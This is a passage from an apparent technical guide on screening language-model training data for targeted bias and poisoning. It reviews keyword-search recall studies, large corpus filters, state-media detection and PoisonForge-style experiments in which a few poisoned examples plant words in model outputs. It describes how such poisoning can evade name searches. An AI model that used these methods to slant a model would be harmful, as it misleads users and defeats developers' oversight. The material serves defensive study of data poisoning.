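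Larger datasets make the choice harder. Draganov and colleagues cite research by Souly and others, which found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, at least for backdoors (hidden behaviours triggered by a particular input). If targeted bias works similarly, 52 poisoned examples could be nearly as dangerous among 5.2 million pairs as among 52,000. But a 5% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 260,000 pairs in the larger dataset, so the developer would have to read a hundred times as much to get the same protection.

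How much harm a false hit does depends on what happens to the flagged text. In *Insider Training* the filters delete whatever they flag, so Draganov and colleagues prioritized a low false positive rate and sought the best detection they could get within that limit. The word-frequency filter then caught 2% to 32% of the poisoned samples, depending on the attack. A developer who reads the flagged pairs loses time instead of data and can accept a longer list. If an LLM judge reads them first, each false hit does very little harm, and even "lovely" may be worth keeping.

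No level of recall is right for everyone. *Optimal database combinations for literature searches in systematic reviews* notes that some medical reviewers would accept losing 5% of the relevant papers, while others want all of them no matter how much work it takes. It also found that one combination of three databases retrieved 96% of the relevant papers across many reviews taken together, but had a 33% chance of missing more than 5% in any single review. A developer with only one dataset to screen should likewise allow for the chance that recall will be lower than the average.

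## Tests of how much keyword searches find

In published tests, keyword searches have found from about 20% to over 99% of what people were looking for. Much of the difference comes from the target. Most people who write about Deloitte call it Deloitte, but people can discuss an accident at length without using the word "accident".

### Lists written from memory

King and colleagues tested how well people choose keywords. They told 43 people, mostly politics students at a selective college, about a set of 10,000 tweets containing "healthcare", and asked for words that would pick out the tweets about Obamacare and no others. The participants could look at a sample of the tweets. The researchers also ran the exercise for the Boston Marathon bombing.

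The median list had eight words for Obamacare and seven for the bombing. The participants produced 149 different words for Obamacare, and 66% of those appeared on only one person's list, compared with 59% of the words for the bombing. No two people wrote the same list, although nearly all the words were sensible ones that the others would have recognised.

King and colleagues explain this with a finding from memory research. Seeing one or two items from a set helps people recall others, but seeing more than a few makes the rest harder to recall. A developer who has just typed "London", "Thames" and "Parliament" may struggle to think of "Holyrood". Students with nothing at stake probably stop sooner than a professional would. The *Phantom Transfer* lists are much longer, but even the UK list left out the Brontës.

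The choice of list also changed the conclusions. King and colleagues ran all 43 bombing lists on the tweets and measured the sentiment of each list's results, using a fixed dictionary to score every word as negative, neutral or positive. The tweets were very negative on average for some lists, slightly negative for others and positive for a few. People in Boston had begun using #BostonStrong to express solidarity, so a list with that hashtag would tend to find more positive tweets than a list of words like "explosion".

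Keyword choice can skew a search for targeted bias, because the words people use for a subject often depend on their opinion of it. King and colleagues give the example of "gay marriage", which supporters now often call "marriage equality". If most of the flagged pairs favor the target, the developer may have listed only the words the target's supporters use.

### Letting a program suggest terms

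People are much better at recognising a good keyword than at recalling one, so King and colleagues had a program make the suggestions. Applied to our developer's data, their method would work like this:

1. The developer collects a reference set of texts that are certainly about the target, such as every pair containing "United Kingdom". The other pairs form the search set.
2. The program trains several classifiers to tell the two sets apart by their words.
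3. It runs the classifiers on the search set and picks out the texts that at least one of them mistakes for members of the reference set. A pair about delays in Whitehall might be among them.
4. It compares the words in those texts with the words in the rest of the search set, and ranks them by how well they separate the two groups.
5. The developer reads the ranked words, adds the useful ones to the list and runs the program again.

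The developer should probably delete "United Kingdom" from the texts before the second step. Otherwise a classifier can separate the sets perfectly by looking for that phrase, and will learn nothing about Whitehall.

King and colleagues deleted their own search terms when they tested the method on the bombing. The reference set was 5,909 tweets with the hashtag #bostonbombings but without the word "boston". The program had to separate another 4,291 tweets about the bombing from 9,892 that mentioned Boston just before it happened. Its best 145 words had about the same recall as the 145 words that the 43 people had come up with between them, and much higher precision. Its word lists also showed that people used "bostonmarathon" for the attack and "marathon" for the race, a distinction few people would think of. But it listed "tsarnaev", the bombers' surname, as a sign that a tweet was irrelevant,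 so someone still has to check the suggestions.

The bombing tweets made up about 30% of that search set. References to the UK are far rarer in Alpaca, so our developer should expect lower precision.

The method can find aliases that an outsider would be unlikely to guess. On Chinese social media, it found "hwd", which users wrote for the murdered businessman Neil Heywood to get past censors. It looks for texts that resemble those already found, so it may miss a slanted answer on a subject that none of those texts discuss.

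### A lawsuit in which searchers overestimated their recall

The best-known test of keyword searching is by Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*. They studied STAIRS, an IBM full-text search program, while a legal team was using it to defend a large corporate lawsuit. The collection held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages.

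Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned these into searches. The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. They read what each search returned and had the paralegals try again as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were good enough.

Blair and Maron measured the results for 40 of the requests. Precision averaged 79%, but recall averaged only 20% and ranged from 2.8% to 78.7%. Only one search reached the 75% recall that the lawyers believed they were getting.

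To estimate recall, the researchers drew random samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find missed documents. The lawyers judged these samples without knowing that the documents came from outside their own search results. The estimate left out any relevant documents elsewhere in the collection, so true recall was probably below 20%. *STAIRS redux* (Blair, 1996) later discussed how this method reduces five major types of uncertainty in such estimates.

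The lawyers were good judges of the documents they saw, and their verdicts hardly changed when Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again. But they saw only what the searches returned, about four-fifths of which was relevant. Our developer could make the same mistake after reading flagged pairs that nearly all concern the UK.

Many of the missed documents used words that nobody had thought to search for. The lawyers wanted everything about an accident, which some writers called an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". People who were criticising someone tended to write "accident", while those who might be to blame preferred phrases like "unfortunate situation". Another search was for "trap correction", which other documents called "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" or the "air truck". The researchers found these names only by following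 leads from one document to the next, and they stopped after more than 40 hours because they ran out of time.

A keyword list for a named target should find more than 20% of the relevant documents, partly because it flags any document that contains at least one of its terms. The paralegals often had to require four or five terms to appear together, because some single words returned over 10,000 documents. If each of five terms appears in 70% of the relevant documents, independently of the others, only 17% of those documents contain all five, but 99.8% contain at least one.

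Salton (1986) discusses the test and lists other ways to raise recall, such as removing suffixes and adding synonyms. STAIRS already let users build a thesaurus, but someone still had to know to include "wire warp" in it.

### Searching for people and organisations

Names are easier to search for than subjects. The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests of search systems, tested searches for named people and organisations on a large scale in 2012. *Building an Entity-Centric Stream Filtering Test Collection for TREC 2012*, by Frank, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, describes the test, called Knowledge Base Acceleration. Research teams received a stream of over 400 million news stories, blog posts and other documents, along with the names of 27 people and two organisations that had Wikipedia articles. Their systems had to pick out documents worth citing in those articles.

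*Multi-step Classification Approaches to Cumulative Citation Recommendation* (Balog, Takhirov and colleagues, 2013) compared three sets of names for finding documents that mentioned particular entities. Aliases for the entities came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia.

| Names searched for | Example | Matches | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title of the Wikipedia article | Aharon Barak | 41,248 | 84.2% | 44.1% |
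| Title and known aliases | Aaron Barak | 70,411 | 97.4% | 29.9% |
| Surname alone, for people | Barak | 12,514,137 | 99.4% | 0.2% |

Adding the aliases raised recall by 13 percentage points and nearly doubled the number of matches. Searching by surname raised recall by only two more points and returned roughly 29,000 extra matches for each additional mention. "Lovely" gave our developer far fewer false hits, at 94 per reference.

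The precision figures are probably too low, because nobody read all 12 million surname matches and the unread ones evidently counted as wrong. The recall figures are probably too high, because Balog and colleagues could count only mentions that human assessors had confirmed, and the organisers had used name matching to choose which documents the assessors read. In their notes for the following year's test, the TREC KBA organisers called their own name matching "high-recall (low-precision)" and expected the teams to find relevant documents that it had missed.

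Frank and colleagues estimated how many relevant documents the organisers had missed by sampling documents that several teams' systems had returned but no assessor had read. The organisers had missed an average of 9% of the relevant documents for each entity. They had missed 50% for Annie Laurie Gaylor and 80% for Jim Steyer because they had listed too few alternative names. A developer screening for one named target could therefore miss most of the relevant documents even if the method's average recall is above 90%.

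### Mentioning an entity and being about it

The assessors decided whether each document mentioned the entity and, separately, how useful it was. They called a document "central" if they would cite it in the entity's Wikipedia article, "relevant" if it had some indirect bearing on the entity, "neutral" if it taught them nothing about the entity, and "garbage" if it was spam or otherwise worthless.

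Of 33,630 judgements of documents that mentioned the entity, 23% were "central", 42% were "relevant" and 35% were "neutral" or "garbage". For example, a web page with the name in its surrounding menus was usually judged garbage, and a remark that a novel's plot owed something to Alexander McCall Smith was judged neutral. Articles by the journalist Charlie Savage were central only if they discussed Savage himself.

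It is also harder for people to judge whether an entity is central to a document. Two assessments of the same document matched about 98% of the time on whether it mentioned the entity, but only about 70% of the time on whether the entity was central.

One team entered a plain search for the entity's name. Liu and Fang report its F-score in *Entity Profile based Approach in Automatic Knowledge Finding*. The F-score combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1 and is high only when both are high. The search scored 0.297 at finding central documents, slightly above the median of 0.289 for all entries. When documents that were relevant but not central also counted, it scored 0.605 against a median of 0.553. So the typical system was no better than a search for the name, and neither was good at finding central documents.

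Liu and Fang improved on this by also counting how many related names from the entity's Wikipedia page appeared in the document, which raised the score for central documents to as much as 0.355. A document still had to contain the entity's own name, so the related names were only supporting evidence, like "GB" on a graded keyword list.

However, the developer shouldn't discard every passing mention. An answer about train timetables that ends with a sneer at Britain could still teach a model to sneer at Britain.

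### References that leave out the name

Some texts refer to a target without naming it. Frank and colleagues looked at a few hundred sources cited in Wikipedia articles about living people and found that about one in twenty never named the person. This is better evidence than the assessors' judgements, because Wikipedia's editors had not chosen the sources by searching for a name.

Gebremeskel and de Vries, in *Entity-Centric Stream Filtering and Ranking*, found more such texts in the 2013 test, which had 141 entities, 20 of them known only from Twitter. Searching for the official name alone found 51% of the relevant documents in the cleaned-up text and 59% in the original web pages. Adding every known alias and parts of names, such as surnames, raised these figures to 78% and 90%. Searches of the cleaned-up text found fewer documents because cleaning had removed some passages containing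 the names. A developer screening training data should search the text exactly as the model will receive it, since a name that cleaning has removed can no longer affect the model.

About 10% of the useful documents matched no form of the name. Gebremeskel and de Vries read 35 of them and found several kinds of indirect reference:

- A blog post about the film *RoboCop* counted as useful for its screenwriter, Joshua Zetumer.
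- A report of drought in two North Dakota counties counted for Joshua Boschee, a politician from that state.
- A notice about watching a gray wolf feed counted for the Red River Zoo.
- A story about mining waste counted for a mining company, Atacocha.

The last of these hardly refers to the company, and in a few cases the researchers could not work out why the assessors thought a document was useful. A stricter definition would give a figure below 10%.

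None of these studies measured how often a keyword search misses a text because of pronouns. The nearest evidence comes from *ToMMeR* (Morand, Tomeh and colleagues, 2025), which describes a small program that finds mentions of entities using a language model's internal activity. The program found 93% of the mentions that people or programs had labelled across 13 collections, but only 42% in one of them, ACE 2005. That collection also labels pronouns, and it includes the article in phrases like "the president", where the program had learned to mark only "president". Some of the misses are therefore differences in where a mention begins, and the program is not a keyword search. Still, the result suggests that a count of names leaves out many of the references in ordinary text.

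Pronouns cause a keyword search to miss a text only if the target's name appears nowhere in it. The search still flags a biography that says "Reagan" once and "he" fifty times. Misses are more likely when a developer cuts long documents into pieces for training and searches each piece separately, because the name may appear only in the first piece. Searching each document before cutting it up, and then flagging all the pieces of any match, would prevent most of these misses.

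Descriptions are harder to find with keywords. One request in the lawsuit was for comments by a company that Blair and Maron call Company A. Its name appeared in over 5,000 documents, too many to read, yet some of the comments the lawyers wanted were in documents that named only the person speaking for the company. The minutes of one meeting about the accident opened with "We all know why we're here", a sentence that no keyword list would connect to the accident.

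### Brand names in short answers

The highest combination of precision and recall comes from a study of company names, *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (Żatuchin, 2026). Żatuchin gave three AI systems 250 questions a buyer might ask, five times each, and counted how often the answers named any of 50 brands. The systems produced 3,614 non-empty answers.

His first program looked for each name as a substring, so it counted the accounting firm EY whenever an answer contained "they", "key" or "journey". After he corrected the program, the number of answers naming EY fell from 2,912 to 437, so about 85% of the original matches were false. The total for all brands fell from 14,005 mentions to 10,463. Matching only whole words accounted for 95% of that reduction. The rest came from requiring capital letters for names that are also ordinary words, and from checking the context of a few names. "Block",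 for example, counted only if the question was about financial technology or a payments term appeared nearby.

The error had changed the study's findings. EY had seemed to be the most frequently recommended consulting firm, appearing in about 95% of answers to questions about consulting. The corrected figure was 59%, which put EY sixth out of ten, and Deloitte was first.

Żatuchin then had two language models check samples of the corrected program's work. They accepted all 300 matches they examined. In 100 complete answers they counted 282 brand mentions, and the program had found 278 of them. The four it missed were all uses of "AWS" without "Amazon". He had not yet finished checking a portion of the models' judgements by hand.

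These results are good partly because the task was easy. The questions prompted the systems to name companies, and the average answer named almost three of the 50 brands. EY appeared in 12% of the answers, compared with 2.2% of Alpaca's samples for the UK, so a given rate of false matches lowered precision less. The brands also needed only 77 names and aliases in total. The two models listed the brands that each answer named, so an answer that recommended "the Big Four" presumably did not count as a missed reference to EY. When Żatuchin wrote 20 sentences designed to confuse the program, it got 14 of them wrong.

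### Which results apply to training data

The answers in the brand study are the closest match to our developer's data, since a language model wrote them in reply to short questions, as with Alpaca. Using word boundaries should therefore help about as much in the developer's data as it did in the study. Recall probably won't be the same 98.6%, because most training examples were not written in reply to a request for names.

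Aliases probably help here too, at least for a person or company whose aliases somebody has already collected. The benefit is less certain for a country, since writers can refer to one through thousands of places, people and institutions. For a target like that, the results of King and colleagues suggest that several people should write lists independently, and that the developer should then combine them and let a program suggest further terms. This takes little effort, and a list that one person writes in an afternoon is likely to leave out many words that the same person would immediately recognize as relevant.

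The lawsuit's 20% is a poor estimate of how much a search for a list of names will find, but it may be more accurate for a search for a theme, such as praise for monarchy.

Most of the writers in these tests also wanted their readers to know whom or what they meant, whereas someone who slants training data may prefer that nobody notices. King and colleagues found some words that Chinese users had invented to get past censors, but did not measure what share of the disguised posts a search for those words would find. None of the recall figures here measures how well a keyword list would find text written to avoid it.

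## What keyword filters did to large training corpora

A developer can read everything a search flags in 52,000 pairs, but not in a pre-training corpus. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a corpus of about 410 million documents for hazardous biology, and their keyword list flagged 8.42% of them, or about 34.5 million. At a minute each, one person working full time would need nearly 280 years to read them. A program therefore has to decide what to do with the flagged documents, and it usually deletes them.

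Most filters that researchers have run at this scale look for a topic, such as biology or AI, rather than one named entity. Names are easier to search for than topics, so the recall of these filters is a poor guide to how well a list of names would do. The filters are more useful for showing what else they delete, how much a second check helps and how the deletions affect the model.

### Removing discussion of AI

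In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues asked whether language models behave badly partly because their training data contains so much text about AIs behaving badly. They compared a model trained on ordinary web text with one trained on the same text after a keyword filter had removed discussion of AI. Pre-training used 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for each model, and midtraining, a final stage with longer and higher-quality texts, used another 50 billion.

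The filter has 685 terms in nine categories. Some terms are enough to flag a document alone, while others count only in combination.

| Category | Terms | Examples | Flags a document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional AIs | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet | Alone |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Alone |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Alone |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, transformer | Alone |
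| Intelligent entities | 128 | AI, robot | With any term from the rows below |
| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, deceives | With an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, evil | With an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | With an intelligent entity |
| Existential risk | 33 | extinction | With an intelligent entity |

Combining terms makes it possible to describe a theme with relatively few terms. The 128 entities and 336 negative terms make 43,008 possible pairs, too many to write out by hand. Requiring a pair also means the filter doesn't flag "robot" in a page about vacuum cleaners unless the page also contains a negative term.

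The filter searches the whole document, and the published rules do not require the two terms to be near each other. A long home-improvement article could match because it recommends a robot vacuum cleaner at the top and describes a dangerous staircase at the end. A report on a robot football tournament would match if it contained the word "goals". Terms that are enough for a match on their own can also flag unrelated documents. If the entries are exactly as printed, "transformer" matches electrical equipment, and "Anthropic", with case ignored, matches the anthropic principle in cosmology.

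The filter flagged 9.30% of the pre-training data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, mostly through the paired terms. The researchers replaced the flagged documents with random repeats of the ones they kept, so that both models would be trained on the same amount of data.

Putting recall before precision suited the experiment because every missed document about a treacherous AI would make the two models more alike. Wrongly deleting an article about staircases would hardly matter among hundreds of millions of documents. To limit the damage, the filter still had to remove less than 10% of the data.

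Their check on recall used 529 documents they had labelled themselves, 230 of which portrayed AIs or other intelligent non-humans in conflict with people. They designed the list to catch all 230, so this is a weak test of how well it would do on new documents. Even with no misses in a fresh random sample of 230, the rule of three would allow a miss rate of up to 1.3%. The sample was also not random, since most of it came from web pages containing science-fiction terms and from collections of writing about AI safety, whose authors tend to use the standard vocabulary. It probably would not have included a story about a scheming machine that the narrator never calls a robot.

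Tice and colleagues give no figure for precision. They describe the flagged texts as mainly about science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government subjects, which suggests that many had little to do with AI. They print an excerpt from one flagged document, a podcast transcript. Most of the excerpt advertises a free course on networking, and at the end a guest predicts "genocidal conflict" between humans and any equally intelligent species.

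The filtered model did behave better. The researchers asked both models what an AI would do in thousands of invented situations, such as designing its own successor, and offered a cooperative and an uncooperative option. Filtering reduced the share of uncooperative choices from 45% to 31% on one set of questions and from 40% to 22% on another. Some of this improvement could have come from removing the other text the filter caught rather than discussion of AI, although removing text about subjects such as ecology seems unlikely to make a model more cooperative. Leaving the data unfiltered and adding about 1% of synthetic documents in which AIs behaved well worked better than filtering, reducing the share of uncooperative choices on the first set of questions to 9%.

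Filtering hardly changed general ability. After further fine-tuning, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks and the unfiltered one 0.49. The largest drop, from 0.33 to 0.28, was on a test of handling individual letters. The researchers trained each model only once, so differences this small could be due to chance.

An average like this would probably not show the main harm of filtering out a named target. Suppose a developer deleted every document that mentioned the United Kingdom. The model might score just as well on arithmetic and common sense but be unable to name the British prime minister. A developer who deletes flagged text should test the model on facts about the target as well as on general ability.

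Despite the benchmark results, Tice and colleagues call their filter "likely unsuitable for production training runs". They needed it to answer a scientific question. For ordinary use, they suggest more precise methods, such as classifiers or multi-stage filters.

### Sending keyword matches to a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter with two stages. A keyword list first selects documents, and a classifier, a small model trained to recognise hazardous biology, then decides which of them to remove. They made the list as follows:

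1. A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read 15,231 biology papers relevant to biological weapons and extracted technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing.
2. The same model checked whether each term was relevant to biological risk when it stood alone.
3. The researchers dropped any term that appeared too often in general biology papers. For each term they kept, at least 40% of its occurrences were in the hazardous set.

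This left 6,178 terms, and a document had to contain at least two of them to reach the classifier. The classifier scored each document from 0 to 1, and the researchers tried two score thresholds for removal.

| | Pre-training documents | Midtraining documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the keyword list | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Removed if the classifier's score exceeds 0.0105 | – | 4.96% |
| Removed if the classifier's score exceeds 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

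The lower threshold is so cautious that it removes even documents the classifier scores as almost certainly harmless. It still kept nearly half of the midtraining documents that the list had flagged. The higher threshold kept 89% of the flagged pre-training documents.

In tests, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58% or 44%, depending on the test set. Both precision figures are higher than the list's precision on web text, because hazardous documents made up more than a third of each test set. For a better estimate, the researchers' other counts can be used. They used Llama to classify about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and it labelled 8,538 of them (11%) as hazardous. With the higher threshold, the classifier also removed about 11% of the flagged pre-training documents, but this isn't independent confirmation, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's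 labels. If 11% is about right, a filter that deletes everything the list flags removes about eight harmless documents for every hazardous one.

The 98% recall has a similar weakness. It was measured almost entirely on scientific papers and on versions of them that a model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The second test set added web documents, but the keyword list had already flagged all of them, so they could not reveal any misses, and nobody measured how much hazardous biology the list overlooked on the web.

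Building and running the whole filter took 0.83% as much arithmetic as training the model. About half of that went to rewriting papers to train the classifier. O'Brien and colleagues do not say how much arithmetic the keyword stage saved, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Classifying the flagged 8.42% of pre-training documents took 0.22% of the training arithmetic, so classifying all of them would have taken about 2.6% if flagged documents were of average length. Flagged documents were probably longer than average, since a long document has more chances to contain two listed terms, so the saving was probably smaller than this estimate implies.

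The filtering looks worse when measured in machine time. It ran on 80 graphics processors for about a day and a half, or 2,880 processor-hours, which is 18% of the about 15,600 used for training. Some of that time may have gone on matching strings, though, which does not need graphics processors.

The second stage seems to have been worthwhile. A model trained on data filtered by the list alone averaged 55.5% on four general benchmarks, slightly below the 56.1% of an unfiltered model. Using the classifier in midtraining raised the average to 57.9%, but most of that gain came from one test of predicting a passage's last word, so it is weak evidence of a general improvement. Scores on hazardous biology questions fell from 39.7% to about 30% with either filter, so keeping the documents that the classifier cleared lost almost none of the benefit.

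Many of the list's mistakes still got past the classifier. Random samples of what the cautious version deleted include an encyclopedia article about a 2020 basketball tournament, a news story about oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting code and a French translation exercise that mentions drought. The first two refer to the Covid-19 pandemic, which the researchers identify as a common source of false positives. In 2020, articles about almost everything mentioned it. A UK list that included "Brexit" would probably produce similar false positives in several years of business news.

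O'Brien and colleagues suspect that deletion works less well against a bias than against knowledge. Precise scientific facts appear in relatively few documents, so a filter can keep a model from learning them. A tendency, such as being rude, does not depend on precise facts, and other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving. Targeted bias is a tendency, so if this reasoning is right, filtering would work less well against it. However, the models in *Alignment Pretraining* became more cooperative after filtering, and cooperation is also a tendency. Neither experiment measured attitudes to a named person or country.

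### Who loses text to false positives

False positives affect some groups more than others. The best-known example is C4, a web corpus from 2020 whose creators removed text containing any entry on a list of offensive words. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) reports that a 2021 audit by Dodge and colleagues linked C4's filtering to a loss of terms for groups vulnerable to discrimination. A word list can easily have this effect because some words are insults in one text and self-descriptions in another, and many words about sex appear in both pornography and health advice.

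Stranisci and Hardmeier measured the effect of seven filters on the same text. They took five samples of about 100,000 English web pages each, found the names of people in them and matched the names to a database that lists each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans. For each filter, they calculated the share of each group's mentions that it would remove. The table gives results for five of the filters.

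| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive-word list used for C4 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality filter favouring text like Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |

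The C4 list removed mentions of women nearly twice as often as mentions of men. The hate-speech list removed far less and affected mentions of post-colonial women most, so the choice of list partly determines whose mentions are removed. The two classifiers removed even fewer mentions of men, but they were three to four times as likely to remove a mention of a Western woman as of a Western man. Replacing a word list with a classifier can therefore reduce removals without making them more equal.

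Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of the word lists and classifiers. But both quality filters they tested removed more mentions of men, and far more text overall. They also did not check which deletions were mistakes. If more of the abusive sentences on the web are about women, even a perfect filter would remove more mentions of women. The table shows whose mentions were removed, which matters for what a model learns about them, but not how much of the loss a better filter would avoid.

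A filter for a named target would also remove unrelated text, mostly about people and places that share its keywords. The Stalin list from *Phantom Transfer* contains "georgia", so a developer who deleted every match would remove much of what a model could learn about Atlanta. The Catholicism list contains "gospel", so deleting its matches would remove a good deal of text about Black American music. The developer may not notice these losses, because people who want less text about Stalin seldom test what their model knows about Atlanta.

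Outsiders would also struggle to notice. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers had become less open about their filters. O'Brien and colleagues similarly complain that reports from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic mention filtering harmful content, but that none explains precisely what the company removed, how it did so or how it checked the results.

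### Searching for state propaganda

Researchers who study government propaganda in training data have a problem closer to our developer's, because they look for slanted text about particular leaders and countries. They use keywords much less than one might expect.

The most detailed study, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open corpus of web text for training language models, for articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the researchers compared the corpus with 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a Communist Party study app.

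The study's companion page, *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, explains the method. A program split every document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared them with those in the state articles. It measured overlap by cosine similarity, which is 0 if two documents share no sequences and 1 if they contain the same sequences in the same proportions. A document counted as a match if its similarity to any state article was at least 0.2.

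If no sequence repeats within a document, the cosine similarity of two documents is the number of sequences they share divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Two documents with 100 sequences each would need to share 20 to reach the threshold of 0.2, since 20 / √(100 × 100) = 0.2. A short post copied entirely from a long article can also match. If the post has 25 sequences and the article has 625, the similarity is 25 / √(25 × 625), which is also 0.2. A shorter extract from the same article would fall below the threshold, as would a thorough paraphrase of any length.

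About 3.1 million of the 189.5 million Chinese documents matched, or 1.64%. That is roughly 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia.

The researchers used keywords only in the next step. They tagged each document that contained certain political terms, such as Xi Jinping's name, and calculated what share of the documents with each term matched state media. The highest share, 24%, was for terms about the Communist Party's plenums, the meetings of its Central Committee. Keywords could therefore find documents about a plenum, but the five-word comparison was needed to identify which ones repeated state media. If a developer had looked for state-media text using the plenum terms alone, about three-quarters of the flagged documents would have been something else by this measure.

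Even a match shows only where the wording came from. A state newspaper's report on a flood may match without praising anyone, while a blogger who admires the government but writes in their own words will not match. To test whether state-media text could slant a model, Waight and colleagues trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on state-media documents. After only 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to Chinese-language questions about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. The effect also spread to other languages, especially those with similar writing systems, so a developer who screens only the English part of a corpus could miss text that affects the model's English answers.

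The experiment shows that such text can shift a model, but 6,400 documents in a row may have more influence than the same documents scattered through a large corpus. For commercial models, whose training data are secret, the evidence is indirect. Nine people compared answers to the same questions in Chinese and English without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 75.3% of the time. State media in the training data would explain this, but so would other differences between what people write in the two languages.

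*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) used web addresses instead of keywords. It compiled 1,183 addresses of state-run and state-funded media and extracted every page from those sites in FineWeb, a family of open training corpora. State media made up only 0.19% of English pages in the 2025 data, but the share was much higher in some languages with little text online, reaching 17.8% in Uyghur and 7.8% in Belarusian.

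The share of the English state-media pages that came from outlets under government editorial control rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Much of the recent increase happened because independent broadcasters such as the BBC began to block web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly did not. The exact figures depend on which outlets count as controlled. Li and colleagues used a classification that had just moved the parent agency of Voice of America into the controlled group. Under the 2022 classification, the share rose from 33% to 82%.

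Searching by web address finds slanted text that never mentions the government behind it. Li and colleagues found that Russia's English-language state media cover international affairs broadly, so a search for "Russia" or "Putin" would miss many of their articles. But searching by address treats every page on a site the same way, so a BBC recipe counts as state media just as an editorial does. It also misses copies on other sites.

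The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, writes nothing original and republishes posts from Russian state media, official websites and Telegram channels. CheckFirst's *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) counts more than 15 million articles on 88 of its sites in 47 languages. A list of official outlets would miss these copies unless it also included the network's own addresses. Comparing five-word sequences would catch copies in the original language but not translations, which presumably account for many of the 47 languages.

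It is less clear how much of this material reaches training data. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) warns that developers may collect it through Wikipedia pages in which the network's claims have appeared, but this identifies a possible route without measuring how much material arrives that way. CheckFirst's total counts what the sites published, and deduplication could remove many repeated articles before training.

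A chatbot's answers also don't establish whether a claim came from its training data. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about seven out of ten answers on topics GDI had chosen because mainstream news hardly covered them. The models could search the web, so they may have found the claims while answering, which cleaning the training data would not prevent. GDI proposes a regularly updated list of sites to exclude, which again relies on web addresses.

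Both methods need information that a training dataset may not include. Two of CulturaX's five sources lack reliable web addresses, which affects about a quarter of its Chinese documents. Our developer has a harder problem, because a supplier's instruction pairs usually have no addresses. If a language model wrote the answers, they may also not share five consecutive words with anything a government has published.

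## Experiments in which the data name the target

In the simplest attacks, the poisoned examples contain the target's name. A developer who suspects the right target can find nearly all of them in seconds by searching for that name, even if the data came without web addresses. The search is much harder for a developer who doesn't know which name to look for, and there may be very few poisoned examples to find.

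### Ten examples in a thousand

For *PoisonForge*, Sun and colleagues trained 12 open models, each on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned instructions asked for creative writing, such as a poem with a given title. The answers mentioned something the instruction had not asked for, such as Guatemala, Michael Jackson, birds or the year 1997. The researchers then gave each model 500 new instructions of the same kind and counted how many of its answers contained the planted word.

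The poem experiment covered 12 models and 16 versions of the poisoned examples. Under the version that worked best for each model, 11 models used the planted word in more than 70% of their poems, and the other used it in 57%. The average over all models and versions was 39%. Even when each poisoned answer contained a fixed word only once, or ten times in the whole dataset, the models still used it in 26% of poems. On unrelated tasks they used it less than 0.5% of the time on average, so a developer who didn't test them on poems would probably miss the problem.

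Ten examples are not always enough. The average success rate was 43% when the researchers fine-tuned these models with LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, but it fell to 5% when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead. Like the McDonald's experiment, this one counted mentions and did not measure praise.

Sun and colleagues did not test any way of screening the data, but we can infer what a search would find. If a developer suspected Guatemala, a search that ignored letter case would find all ten examples and probably few others. A case-sensitive search for "Guatemala" would find none of them, because the researchers wrote the planted word in capitals. A developer with no suspicions would see ten mentions of a country in about a thousand examples, which would probably not seem odd, since about 22 of every thousand pairs in Alpaca mention the United Kingdom.

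Searching the data for a target noticed in a model's behaviour can also fail. In one version, the poisoned answers mentioned various years rather than a single one. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the trained models used 39 on average, 82% of which were absent from those examples. A developer who noticed that a model often mentioned 1983 and searched the data for "1983" would therefore probably find nothing wrong. For places, about half the names the models used were absent from the poisoned examples.

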